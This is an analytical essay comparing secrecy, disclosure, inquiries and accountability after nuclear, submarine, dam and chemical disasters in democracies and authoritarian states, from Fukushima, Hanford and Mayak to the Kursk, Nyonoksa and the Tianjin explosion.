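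Nobody died of radiation sickness from the Fukushima accident. The Japanese government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation, while Fukushima Prefecture counts more than 2,000 deaths from the strain of evacuation and its aftermath. Moving people quickly can itself cause deaths, though it is often said to be a strength of authoritarian states.

TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, took about two months to acknowledge publicly that the cores had melted. In 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could rise more than 15 metres at the site, but it gave the regulator that figure only four days before the 2011 disaster.

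The Japanese government, parliament, an independent foundation, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan and TEPCO itself all held inquiries into the Fukushima accident. The parliamentary commission was the first of its kind in the country's constitutional history, according to the International House of Japan (2026). It blamed long-standing collusion between regulators and industry and concluded that the accident "could and should have been avoided", according to Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time. In 2012 it replaced the regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Soviet inspectorate had a similar conflict of interest until 1984.

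Elections and a free press had not kept Japan's regulator independent or forced TEPCO to act on its own calculation. Their effect was clearer after the accident, when a public body could blame the government and the country's largest power company without anyone's permission.

### Hanford and Mayak

The closest match between a democracy and an authoritarian state is between two factories, Hanford in Washington State and Mayak in the southern Urals. Both made plutonium for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and both were military secrets. The historian Kate Brown compared them in her book *Plutopia* and discussed the book in a Carnegie Council interview, also titled *Plutopia* (2017).

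Brown estimates that each plant released about 350 million curies of radioactivity over four decades (a curie is 0.037 TBq), compared with 50 to 100 million from Chernobyl. A review of her book in Physics World puts the figure at no less than 200 million for each plant. These totals are a poor guide to harm because they combine short-lived and long-lived substances. Hanford's cooling water carried about 110 million curies into the Columbia River, most of it short-lived, according to the campaign group Columbia Riverkeeper (2026).

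Comparing releases of iodine-131 is fairer. Columbia Riverkeeper puts Hanford's at about 725,000 curies between 1944 and 1957, compared with 15 to 24 curies at Three Mile Island. Hanford's total was roughly 15 times the release from the Windscale fire, and hardly anyone outside the weapons programme knew about Hanford's releases.

Most of the pollution at both plants was deliberate. Workers released waste into rivers, into the ground and through chimneys as part of normal production. In 1962 Hanford's planners estimated the cost of an artificial lake to hold contaminated water and found that using the river was cheaper.

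American democracy did little to restrain them, partly because it hardly applied at the site. The federal government owned Richland, where Hanford's employees lived, and Brown found that the town had no elections or private property. Employees in both countries got good housing, schools and pay, while soldiers, prisoners and migrant workers did much of the dirtiest work. She found one whistle-blower at Mayak over four decades, a KGB agent, and none at Hanford until the 1980s. She also describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission smeared a scientist whose study in the 1970s pointed to cancers along the Columbia River. A secret AI programme in a democracy could escape outside scrutiny in a similar way.

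Mayak still did more harm to its neighbours. For three years it dumped 3.2 million curies of high-level waste into the Techa, a much smaller river than the Columbia, without telling the villagers who drank from it. Then on 29 September 1957, less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a waste tank exploded after its cooling system failed. Historians call this the Kyshtym accident, after a nearby town, because Mayak's own town did not appear on maps. The accident rates 6 on the seven-level international scale of nuclear events, one level below Chernobyl and Fukushima. Soviet authorities moved about 10,000 people away, most of them only after many months.

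The health studies support the same conclusion. Russian and American researchers followed about 30,000 people from the Techa villages and found that leukaemia and other cancers rose with dose. At Hanford, a federally funded study of about 3,400 people exposed as children reported in 2002 that it had found no link between dose and thyroid disease. Brown is scathing about government science on Hanford, which she thinks avoided the difficult questions for decades. She also cites a finding that 97% of people in the Techa communities have a chronic health problem, but it is hard to tell how many of these problems were caused by radiation without a similar community for comparison.

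Hanford's managers released the first large set of documents about the contamination in 1986, three years before the Soviet government acknowledged the Kyshtym explosion. Another 270,000 pages on Hanford became available in 1994, and the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had described the Kyshtym explosion in 1976. For about four decades, a democracy kept this kind of secret almost as well as a dictatorship, but the secrecy ended differently. Local journalists and campaigners used existing laws to put pressure on Hanford, while Soviet disclosure came only after the political system loosened.

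The contrast is sharper in the treatment of victims. Congress set up compensation for sick nuclear weapons workers in 2000, and people who had lived downwind of Hanford sued its contractors, though the last of those cases settled only in 2015. Russia passed a compensation law for Mayak's victims in 1993. But Nadezhda Kutepova, a campaigner who helped them make claims, fled to France in 2015 after state television accused her of espionage.

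### China's reactors

China had about 60 reactors in operation in 2025 and 2026 and was building more than any other country. Its government says none of them has ever had an event at level 2 or above on the international scale, where 1 is an anomaly and 7 is a major accident. Outsiders can't easily check this, because countries rate their own events and, as Wheatley and colleagues complain, the IAEA publishes no historical database of the ratings. They found ratings for only 26% of the Asian events they studied, though they found even fewer for North America, at 20%.

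The best-known fault came to light in June 2021 at Taishan, near Hong Kong. The Chinese company CGN runs the plant, and the French company EDF owns 30% of it. Press reports described a warning of an "imminent radiological threat", as quoted in *Five failed fuel rods at Franco-China's Taishan Unit 1* by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear. According to World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*, CGN announced on 13 June that the reactor was running at full power and had released no radiation, and the next day EDF disclosed a build-up of radioactive gases in the cooling water. The first official explanation came on 16 June, when China's environment ministry said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had been damaged, according to S&P Global's *China's Taishan-1 reactor has five damaged fuel rods* (2021).

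According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2021), the ministry also denied a CNN report that the regulator had raised the acceptable level of radiation outside the plant to avoid a shutdown. The regulator did confirm that it had approved limits on radioactive gas in the cooling water, according to a news report reposted by Energy Bulletin. These are different limits, so CNN may have confused them.

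A few damaged rods are common in reactors everywhere, but EDF said in July that it would have shut the Taishan reactor down if it had been in France. CGN shut it down at the end of that month, after "lengthy conversations" between French and Chinese engineers, according to Space War's *China nuclear reactor shut down for maintenance after damage*. The case is weak evidence that China runs its reactors dangerously. It is better evidence about how China discloses problems, since the official explanation came only after foreign reporters had the story and a foreign shareholder had confirmed part of it.

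### What so few accidents can establish

Wheatley and colleagues estimated the cost of 174 nuclear accidents between 1946 and 2014 instead of using the official ratings. They then compared how often accidents costing more than $20 million had occurred per reactor-year in different regions since 1980.

| Region | Accidents, 1980–2014 | Reactor-years | Accidents per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
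| North America | 31 | 4,212 | 7.4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1,154 | 4.3 |
| Asia | 13 | 3,713 | 3.5 |
| Western Europe | 12 | 4,813 | 2.5 |

North America has the worst figures, but probably not because its plants are the most dangerous. The count, like EM-DAT's, depends on press coverage, in this case coverage in English. An accident's cost also includes fines and court claims, which makes countries where victims can sue look worse. Eastern Europe's rate is higher than Western Europe's, but it is based on only five accidents, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Much of the region also became democratic during the period. The Asian figure combines China with Japan, South Korea and India.

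Ranking accidents by cost is no better for comparing political systems. Fukushima accounts for about 60% of all the damage in the data, and 11 of the 15 costliest accidents happened in democracies. The data also exclude the routine dumping at Hanford and Mayak, because they cover only unintentional events.

The regions in the table had two level 7 accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 13,892 reactor-years. Eastern Europe had 8% of the reactor-years and one of the two accidents. If every reactor had been equally risky, there would have been about a 16% chance of at least one happening there. This is mild evidence that Eastern European reactors were more dangerous. The known flaws in Chernobyl's design are much stronger evidence.

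At the average rate of one level 7 accident in about 7,000 reactor-years, a Chinese fleet of 60 reactors would have one roughly every 116 years. Even at ten times that rate, the fleet would have about a 42% chance of going a decade without one.

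## Russian accidents from the Kursk to Nyonoksa

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but Russia kept most of its submarines, reactors and weapons plants, and many of the officials who ran them. If secrecy and ignored warnings were products of Communist rule, they should have faded in the 1990s. They might have returned as Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, tightened control of the press and the courts. Russia scored 6 on the Polity scale in 2000, just inside the democratic range, and 4 from 2007.

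Accidents in 2000, 2009 and 2019 allow only a rough test of this idea, because two of the three were military and the first followed a decade in which the navy had very little money.

### The Kursk, 2000

On 12 August 2000 the nuclear-powered submarine Kursk was in the Barents Sea for Russia's largest naval exercise in ten years. Its crew was preparing to fire a practice torpedo that ran on concentrated hydrogen peroxide. Peroxide supplies the oxygen a torpedo needs to burn fuel underwater, but it breaks down violently into steam and oxygen when it touches certain metals. Official investigators concluded that peroxide leaked and exploded at 11:29. About two minutes later the fire set off between five and seven warheads, and the submarine sank to a depth of 108 metres with 118 people aboard.

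The danger of peroxide torpedoes was well known, and Britain had given them up after one exploded aboard HMS Sidon in 1955 and killed 13 people. Russia's prosecutor-general, Vladimir Ustinov, found that some parts of the Kursk's torpedo were years past their service life, that the crew had never handled the type, and that the officers who authorised its use had no power to do so (RFE/RL 2002). The navy's commander, Vladimir Kuroyedov, admitted that the navy had "placed unfounded trust" in the weapon, according to CBS News. Barany (2004) notes in *The Tragedy of the Kursk* that investigators had found many of the same problems after the submarine Komsomolets sank in 1989.

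The fleet was slow to react. Its flagship recorded the explosions, but nobody suspected trouble aboard the Kursk for three and a half hours, and the fleet took another hour and a half to begin calling it. These times come from a Norwegian intelligence report quoted in The Intercept's *Sinking of Russian Nuclear Submarine Known to West Much Earlier Than Stated* (2019). The fleet commander, Admiral Vyacheslav Popov, ordered a search nine hours after the explosions. The submarine had an emergency buoy to float up and transmit its position, but someone had blocked it, and nobody had checked it for several years, the submariners' leader Igor Kurdin told RFE/RL (2010).

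Twenty-three men had survived in the rearmost compartment. The first firm evidence of survivors was a note that divers later recovered from the body of Lieutenant Dmitry Kolesnikov (Sekretarev, 2000, *23 sailors were alive in doomed Russian vessel*). Kolesnikov wrote it between 1:34 and 3:15 that afternoon, according to the environmental group Bellona (2000). The men probably died some hours later, when an oxygen-producing cartridge fell into oily water and started a fire.

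Russian rescue vehicles repeatedly failed to attach to the escape hatch. Britain, Norway and the United States offered help, but Russia did not ask for any until 16 August. A British rescue submarine arrived three days after the request, and Norwegian divers opened the hatch on 21 August. Many people have blamed the delay for the men's deaths. But if the men lived for only a few hours, foreign rescuers could not have reached them in time even if Russia had asked at once. Waiting was still a terrible decision, because officials did not know how long the men would live.

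The navy's public statements were false from the start. On 14 August it announced that the Kursk had run into minor technical difficulties, that rescuers were in contact with the crew and that everyone aboard was alive. *The Kursk Accident* (Chuen, Moltz and Sokov, 2000), a log kept at the time, records the changing explanations. On Monday Kuroyedov blamed a collision, on Tuesday he blamed a torpedo, and by Thursday the government commission was blaming a collision again. The defence ministry's newspaper published an article online in which a former admiral called the new liquid-fuelled torpedoes more dangerous. The next day, an article with the same title but no mention of the torpedoes replaced it. Senior officers blamed a NATO submarine for more than two years, although seismologists had concluded by February 2001 that the first event was an explosion.

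In the first days after Chernobyl, Soviet citizens heard little beyond brief official statements. After the Kursk sank in 2000, private television channels and newspapers attacked the navy daily. The authorities refused to release the crew list, so a reporter bought it from an officer for 18,000 roubles. When Putin met the families, state television edited out their anger, but the newspaper Kommersant printed a transcript from a German channel's recording. The Sunday Times (2000) described the official response as Soviet in flavour and the public's reaction as "distinctly post-Soviet".

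This pressure seems to have worked, at least in part. In 2002 the government published a four-page summary of Ustinov's 133 volumes, over the objections of senior naval officers. The military analyst Pavel Felgenhauer told RFE/RL that the Kremlin had decided a cover-up would do it more harm than the truth. But Ustinov held nobody responsible. Putin had dismissed 17 admirals and senior officers in 2001, in an order that did not mention the Kursk. *Putin's Power Vertical Stretches Back to Kursk*, a 2010 column in The Moscow Times, complained that Popov later became a senator.

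Putin also learned to control how television portrayed him, the writer Tony Wood told The Intercept. In April 2001 the state gas company took over NTV, the leading private channel. By the fifteenth anniversary, surveys showed that Russians believed their leaders had done everything they could to save the crew, according to the Moscow Times column *If Kursk Sank Today, It Could Set Off War* (2015).

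The navy did improve in some ways. It began practising submarine rescue with other countries, and in 2005 it accepted British help quickly enough to save the crew of a small submarine trapped in the Pacific. But Kurdin said that a new rescue vessel begun that year was little more than 10% complete in 2010.

### USS Thresher and SUBSAFE

The closest American comparison is USS Thresher, a nuclear submarine that sank during a deep-diving test off Cape Cod on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. A Navy court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which caused electrical faults and shut down the reactor. The crew then could not force enough air into the ballast tanks to surface, probably because ice had blocked the air lines.

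The U.S. Navy had been warned too. Before the Thresher's last voyage, shipyard workers tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14% below standard. The submarine went to sea with most of the others untested. The United States had ample money, a free press and an elected Congress, but its navy still made much the same kind of mistake as the Russians made with their torpedoes.

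The US Navy learned more from the loss of USS Thresher in 1963. Within months it set up the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE), which covers every system exposed to sea pressure or needed to recover from flooding. A part can go into one of those systems only if documents trace it from the raw metal through manufacture and testing to installation. This makes submarines more expensive. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not completed SUBSAFE certification. Mark Kramer pointed out in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, that nobody has established why the Scorpion sank.

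The Navy created SUBSAFE with little public disclosure. Congress held hearings on the Thresher and published part of the testimony, but the Navy kept most of the inquiry's files secret for more than half a century. It began releasing them in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued and a judge ordered it to. An organisation can therefore learn from an accident without telling the public much, if its leaders want to know what went wrong and will pay to fix it.

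Democracies were secretive about the Kursk as well. Norway's military said it had not realised there had been an accident until the Monday, but The Intercept shows that Norwegian intelligence had reported the sinking, with the position and depth, on the Saturday. A commentary republished by the Carnegie Endowment (2000) argued that Britain and the United States should disclose where their own submarines had been, since they could hardly condemn Russian secrecy while withholding information themselves.

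Submarine losses are only weak evidence of which side ran its submarines more safely. Five Soviet or Russian nuclear submarines have sunk, compared with two American ones, excluding one that the Soviet navy scuttled and one that sank under tow after retirement. If the two fleets had been the same size and equally safe, the Russian side would still have had about a 23% chance of suffering at least five of the seven losses. Counting only the years since 1968 gives five Soviet or Russian losses and no American ones, but that comparison is unfair to the Russians because it starts just after an American loss.

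### Sayano-Shushenskaya, 2009

Sayano-Shushenskaya, in Siberia, is Russia's largest hydroelectric plant. On 17 August 2009, one of its ten turbine units broke loose and water flooded the turbine hall, killing 75 people.

Engineers had overhauled unit 2 between January and March. It returned to service already vibrating at the maximum permitted level, and staff tried to avoid using it, according to *The Dam Buck Stops Nowhere*, a column in The Moscow Times. Then a fire at another power station on the evening of 16 August forced Sayano-Shushenskaya to do more of the work of balancing the grid. That night its output swung between 2,800 and 4,400 megawatts, and unit 2 took the largest swings, according to NS Energy. The steel studs that held down the turbine's cover had been weakening through metal fatigue, in which repeated stress makes small cracks grow. By morning, vibration at the turbine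 bearing had reached 840 microns, against a limit of 160, according to Russia's Investigative Committee. The studs snapped, and the water pressure threw the 1,500-ton unit 14 metres into the air. Short circuits then cut the plant's power and disabled its safety systems.

The official response was far more open than it had been for the Kursk. The industrial safety regulator published a 140-page report within seven weeks. According to Claims Journal (2009), the report listed six people whose decisions had contributed to the accident, including Anatoly Chubais, the former head of the state electricity monopoly. Chubais had approved the plant for service in 2000 despite its documented defects. He replied that money was short and that closing the plant until he could replace crucial parts would have been a catastrophe for Siberia's economy. Managers in any country might make that argument, but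 a lack of money is a less convincing excuse for a fault that staff could measure for months on a machine they could switch off.

A parliamentary commission also investigated and found that a company affiliated with the plant's managers had carried out poor repairs, according to The Moscow Times' *Lawmakers Seek 6 Firings in Dam Disaster*. The commission held 20 officials responsible, but named no senior figure at RusHydro, the state-controlled owner. Courts eventually convicted seven plant employees. RusHydro replaced all the turbines, and the reconstruction cost 41 billion roubles, or $880 million, according to The Moscow Times (2014).

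Journalists had less freedom than those running the inquiries. Two days after the accident, prosecutors opened a defamation case against Mikhail Afanasyev, a local editor who had challenged the official response (Committee to Protect Journalists, *Journalist faces jail for blogging on Russian explosion*, 2009). Weeks later, unknown attackers broke his jaw, and the Committee called for an investigation (*Online journalist beaten in southern Siberia*, 2009). Nobody has established the attackers' motive. Police arrested Afanasyev again in 2022, and a court later sentenced him to five and a half years in prison for "fake" information about the army.

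### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, a village on the White Sea, killed five specialists from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. The defence ministry first announced that a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had exploded and that radiation was normal. But officials in Severodvinsk, a city about 30 km away, reported on their website that radiation had risen briefly, then deleted the notice. Rosatom later acknowledged that its staff had been working on an "isotope power source".

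Five days after the explosion, Russia's weather service confirmed that radiation in Severodvinsk had reached 16 times its usual level. It peaked at 1.78 microsieverts an hour and returned to normal within about two and a half hours, so residents received only a small fraction of the dose from a chest X-ray. The service later identified short-lived forms of strontium, barium and lanthanum in its samples. Most outside experts concluded that a reactor had been involved, because splitting uranium atoms produces these substances and an ordinary isotope battery would not.

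The most likely source is the Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. Russia had tested it four times between November 2017 and February 2018. A US State Department official told the United Nations in October 2019 that the accident happened while workers were recovering a missile from the seabed after a failed test. Russia has never confirmed this, but the American account fits the isotopes and the location.

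The worst failure was in how officials treated hospital staff. Ambulances took some of the injured to an ordinary hospital in Arkhangelsk. Doctors told reporters that nobody warned the staff there that the patients were contaminated. Security officers later had staff sign promises not to talk about it. Tests found radioactive caesium-137 in one doctor, and regional officials suggested that it had come from food. Military secrecy could justify hiding the missile's design, but telling a surgeon to wear protective clothing would have revealed very little about it.

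Four Russian radiation stations also stopped sending data to the global network that monitors for nuclear tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Two stopped within two days of the explosion, and the other two followed. Russian operators reported network problems, while a deputy foreign minister pointed out that sending the data was voluntary. Some of the stations later resumed transmitting and supplied missing readings. Deliberate interruption seems more likely than technical faults at four stations in one week.

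Nyonoksa followed two similar cases. In autumn 2017 monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, probably from the Mayak plant, and Russia denied any accident. In July 2019 a fire on a secret deep-diving submarine killed 14 sailors, and the Kremlin classified the details.

### Tests and accidents since 2025

Russia continued to develop the Burevestnik. In October 2025 its chief of the general staff told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours. Outsiders have no complete list of failed tests, so they cannot estimate how often the programme has accidents.

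The war in Ukraine has made Russia's conventional weapons factories more dangerous. In August 2025 an explosion at the Elastik explosives plant in Ryazan region killed more than 20 people, at the same site where an explosion had killed 17 in 2021. In October 2025 a blast at a munitions plant in Kopeysk, in the Urals, killed 23. These accidents are poor evidence about the effects of regime type, because wartime factories handle more explosives and work faster, and Ukrainian attacks can make it hard to tell accidents from sabotage. The United States had a similar disaster twelve days before the Kopeysk blast, when an explosion at a munitions plant in Tennessee killed 16. The second disaster at the Ryazan site is more worrying, because it suggests that the first did not lead to adequate changes.

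### Regime, military secrecy and money

| Accident | Type of site | First official account | What the public learned from the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresher, 1963 | Military | Loss announced within a day | Partial findings at first; many more files from 2020 |
| Kursk, 2000 | Military | False, after two days | Four-page summary after two years |
| Sayano-Shushenskaya, 2009 | Civilian | Prompt | 140-page report after seven weeks |
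| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Military | False about radiation, same day | No full report |

Russia was less democratic in 2009 than in 2000, yet it disclosed more about the dam accident, and sooner, than it had about the Kursk. This difference has more to do with the Kursk being military and the dam civilian than with the type of regime. Chubais was also a convenient person to blame for the dam accident, because many Russians already hated him for his part in the privatisations of the 1990s.

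Shrinking budgets explain part of what happened to the Kursk. The military analyst Michael Kofman told The Intercept that Russia had inherited much of the Soviet navy with "a tiny fraction of its budget". Two submarines built to carry rescue vehicles had sat in a shipyard since 1994 for lack of repair money, and the main rescue ship was a converted timber carrier that could not hold its position in a storm. But lack of money does not explain why admirals made up a collision. By 2019 Russia had much more money for its armed forces, and officials still concealed the danger from the doctors in Arkhangelsk.

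The effect of the regime is clearest in outsiders' ability to challenge military secrecy. In the United States, a retired officer sued the Navy and won. After the Kursk sank in 2000, reporters and families forced the Russian government to abandon a false story within two years. After Nyonoksa, doctors could talk to journalists only anonymously, and no parliament or court made the government explain what had exploded.

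## The Tianjin explosion of 2015 and other chemical disasters

On 12 August 2015, a chemical warehouse exploded in Tianjin, a port city in northern China. It belonged to Ruihai International Logistics, a private company that stored dangerous goods on their way through the port. Military secrecy, which explains much of how Russia handled the Kursk and Nyonoksa accidents, cannot explain what happened there. Most of the detail about the explosion comes from the State Council's *天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告* (2016), the report of an investigation that China's cabinet ordered.

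### The explosion

The fire started in nitrocellulose, a cotton-like material used in lacquers. Nitrocellulose slowly breaks down and gives off heat, so suppliers keep it damp with water or alcohol. Ruihai's suppliers packed it in plastic bags tied with string instead of sealed, and workers sometimes tore the packaging by handling it roughly. The investigators found that all the alcohol could evaporate from a torn package in two hours at 50°C. The air temperature in Tianjin reached 36°C that day, and in tests at 35°C the inside of a shipping container rose above 65°C. Some of the nitrocellulose dried out, heated up faster than the container could lose heat, and caught fire shortly before 22:52.

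The fire spread through neighbouring containers to Ruihai's 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that is stable at ordinary temperatures but can explode above about 400°C. Safety rules banned companies from storing it in the port and required them to move it straight on or off the ship. The first explosion came at 23:34:06, with the force of about 15 tonnes of TNT. The second, 31 seconds later, was equivalent to about 430 tonnes and left a crater 97 metres across.

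Firefighters from a station across the road had arrived by 22:56. They asked Ruihai's staff what was burning, but nobody knew. Containers blocked the lane they needed, so they sprayed water on the nearby stacks and then pulled back to the edge of the burning area. They didn't know about the ammonium nitrate, so they had little reason to retreat further.

The explosions killed 165 people and left eight missing. Of these 173 people, 104 were firefighters, 80 of them from the port's own fire service. Another 798 people needed hospital treatment.

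Chinese rules required large warehouses of this kind to be at least 1,000 metres from public buildings and main transport routes. Ruihai's was 560 metres from a residential block and 630 metres from a train station, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Doubt cast over Tianjin explosion site's permits and licenses*. The explosions damaged 231 residential buildings.

### How Ruihai evaded the rules

On the night of the fire, Ruihai held about 11,400 tonnes of dangerous goods. It had nearly 54 times as much potassium nitrate as the site's design allowed, and more than 42 times as much sodium cyanide, a deadly poison. In 2015 it was moving about 60,000 tonnes of dangerous goods a month, more than it was approved to handle in a year.

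The men who controlled the company were Yu Xuewei, a former manager at the state chemicals group Sinochem, and Dong Shexuan, whose father had been the port's police chief. Both hid their ownership. The South China Morning Post reported that Dong held 45% of the shares through a schoolmate and Yu held 55% through another proxy. According to the Observer-Reporter, Dong told the state news agency Xinhua that his own connections "cover police and fire" and that Yu's covered work safety, customs, port management and other agencies. Dong was in detention at the time and may not have spoken freely, but the investigators' findings support his account.

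Ruihai began converting its yard in March 2013 without the necessary approvals, on land the city had set aside for ordinary warehouses. Yu gave two port officials money, shopping cards and golf outings. One of them, Li Zhigang, issued five special approvals in place of a proper licence, which he did for no other company. These approvals lapsed twice, and Ruihai operated for 11 months without permission. It received its full licence on 23 June 2015, seven weeks before the explosion.

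Other checks failed too. A subsidiary of the port company changed "dangerous goods store" to "warehouse" on Ruihai's planning application but left the original words on the attached drawing. Staff at the port company noticed the discrepancy but approved the application anyway. The rules required two different firms to carry out the project's two safety assessments, but one consultancy did both and concealed serious problems in them.

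Nobody was clearly in charge of the site. The port's fire service answered mainly to the transport ministry in Beijing, although control of the port had passed to the city. The city had delegated some of its planning and construction checks to Tianjin Port Group, the state company that ran the port as a business. The fire began in an area under customs control, which fire inspectors had never entered despite visiting Ruihai several times.

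*Case study of the Tianjin accident* (2019) treats the explosion as a typical problem of emerging economies, which often pass safety laws before they can enforce them. This explanation fits the confusion among the regulators better than it fits Ruihai's licences, because the officials had the power to stop the company and chose to help it.

### Censorship, the official report and the trials

The authorities quickly restricted news of the explosion. Censors told websites to rely on official reports, and within three days the internet regulator had closed or suspended 50 sites for spreading "rumours". Television channels cut away from press conferences when reporters began asking questions.

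Chinese journalists still found out a good deal. The financial magazine Caijing linked the police chief's son to Ruihai within days, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Son of former Tianjin police chief linked to company behind explosions* (2015). Xinhua published its interviews with the owners a week after the explosion, which many people saw as an attempt to calm public anger, according to International Business Times' *Tianjin explosions* (2015).

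Lawyers were less free to act. The authorities had arrested or detained more than 200 civil rights and public-interest lawyers in July and early August 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China detains more suspects over deadly chemical disaster in Tianjin* (2015). Critics said these lawyers might have challenged a warehouse like Ruihai's.

The State Council's official report, published in February 2016, was far more open than the early coverage. In more than 100 pages, it traced each licence and named over 170 people, from clerks to a vice-minister of transport. It also criticised Tianjin's government for releasing information too slowly. It recommended telling the public where major chemical hazards were, but it also advised local governments to plan how to guide public opinion after an accident.

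Police took action against 24 company employees and consultants, and prosecutors pursued 25 officials. The investigators recommended formal discipline for another 74 people. In November 2016 courts sentenced 49 people. Yu received a suspended death sentence, which in China usually becomes life imprisonment.

The investigation was not independent. The cabinet that ordered it also controlled Sinochem, and Yu was a director of a Sinochem subsidiary, as the Southeast Missourian's *China blast site owner on state firm's board* reported. The recommended punishments went no higher than vice-mayors and vice-ministers, and no opposition party or independent court could ask whether more senior officials should have been punished too.

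### Were Ruihai's connections typical?

Ruihai's owners may have been unusual. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) looked for a similar pattern in 276 listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as chemicals, mining, metals and construction. Fisman and Wang called a company connected if one of its top managers had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a government post of at least the same rank.

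From 2008 to 2013, politically connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at unconnected companies. Connected companies were also larger and more often state-owned. After adjusting for these differences, and for industry and province, Fisman and Wang estimated that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times as high.

To test whether companies with dangerous work simply hire more former officials, Fisman and Wang compared the same companies in years with and without a connected manager. This removes the effect of any fixed feature of a company, such as an unusually dangerous mine. They also recorded connections at the start of each year, before that year's accidents. These companies averaged 0.039 deaths per 1,000 workers without a connected manager. The rate was about 0.05 higher with one, so it more than doubled.

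This still does not prove that the connections caused the deaths, since a company might hire a former official just as it starts a riskier project. But connected companies' shares fell by about 8% more than other companies' in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. If companies had hired these managers to deal with accidents they expected, such an accident should have worried investors less. Connected companies also had about three times as many accidents with three or more deaths. These are harder to hide, so more honest reporting by connected companies seems unlikely to explain the gap in deaths.

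There is less evidence about how the connections worked. In years without deaths, newspapers reported no major safety violations at companies with a connected manager. When the same group of companies had no connected manager, the rate was 4.6%. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance. In years with deaths, the rate was about 16% with or without a connected manager. Connections may therefore have kept inspectors away until somebody died, but they seem to have given little protection afterwards.

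The link weakened where officials' promotion depended on meeting safety targets. China sets each province a yearly limit on accidental deaths, and provinces introduced these promotion rules at different times. In provinces that introduced them during the study, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at the others. Deaths were already falling across China, but the difference remained after Fisman and Wang allowed for separate trends in each province. Some of the fall may reflect underreporting, because the rules also gave officials a reason to hide deaths.

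Ruihai would not have counted as politically connected in this study, because it was not a listed company and its owners had never held high enough office. The study is good evidence that political connections weaken safety enforcement in China. But companies in democracies also hire former officials, and the study covers no democracies, so it cannot show whether these connections do more damage in China than elsewhere.

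### Chemical disasters elsewhere

| Accident | Regime at the time | Substance | Deaths | Prior warnings | Inquiry | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | Democracy, poor | Methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas | 5,295 officially; some estimates exceed 15,000 | Fatal leak in 1981, company audit in 1982, newspaper articles | Government scientists reported in 1985; a judicial inquiry closed without a report | $470 million settlement; two-year sentences for seven men in 2010 |
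| Toulouse, France, 2001 | Democracy, rich | Ammonium nitrate | 31 | Nothing specific; safety studies had overlooked the risk | Government inspectors, parliament and courts | Company fine of €225,000; suspended sentence for the plant's director |
| West, Texas, 2013 | Democracy, rich | Ammonium nitrate | 15 | Small federal fines over another chemical | Independent federal board, published in 2016 | Proposed fine of $118,300; no criminal convictions |
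| Xiangshui, China, 2019 | Authoritarian | Nitrated chemical waste | 78 | Inspectors listed 13 hazards in 2018 | State Council report after eight months | Sentences for 53 people, including 20 years for the general manager |
| Beirut, Lebanon, 2020 | Hybrid | Ammonium nitrate | More than 200 | Repeated letters from customs officers; a security report weeks before | Judicial inquiry that politicians repeatedly obstructed | No convictions in the first five years |

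The deadliest chemical accident in history happened in India, a democracy. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The reaction heated the tank until about 40 tonnes of gas escaped over the poor districts nearby. Managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration, and the equipment for neutralising or burning off escaping gas was out of service or inadequate.

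India was still a democracy in 1984 by V-Dem's standard, and it had a free press. The journalist Rajkumar Keswani had been warning in print since 1982 that the Union Carbide plant could destroy Bhopal, but neither the company nor the state government acted. The state had few factory inspectors who understood chemical hazards, and voters and courts did not make up for that shortage. India's poverty probably mattered more here than its form of government.

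Rich democracies have also stored ammonium nitrate near people's homes. The plant at Toulouse was about 3 km from the city centre, with houses just outside its fence. In West, Texas, a school, a nursing home and a block of flats stood within about 200 metres of the fertiliser store. As at Tianjin, a fire there set off the ammonium nitrate, and most of the dead (12 of 15) were emergency responders.

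The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion in West, Texas, listed 32 other ammonium nitrate explosions since 1916, with nearly 1,500 deaths in all, according to *众多的重复事故！* (2016), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. About 500 of those deaths occurred when a ship exploded at Texas City in 1947.

Officials in Beirut left 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate in a port warehouse from 2014 until it exploded in 2020, although customs officers had written to judges several times asking for permission to remove it. Lebanon had contested elections and fairly lively newspapers, but its courts were weak. Its parties had also divided the port's administration among themselves, so elections did little to make any one official responsible for the warehouse.

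China punished people much faster than the democracies did. Its courts sentenced 49 people within 15 months of Tianjin, while the French case took 18 years to reach its final ruling. The explosions at Tianjin and other Chinese plants also prompted an overhaul of chemical safety, according to Scientific American's *Firm in China Chemical Blast Skirted Safety Rules*. But neither the punishments nor the overhaul prevented another disaster. Less than four years after Tianjin, chemical waste at a factory in Xiangshui heated up by itself and exploded, much as the nitrocellulose at Ruihai had caught fire. The company had been storing the waste illegally, some of it for more than seven years.

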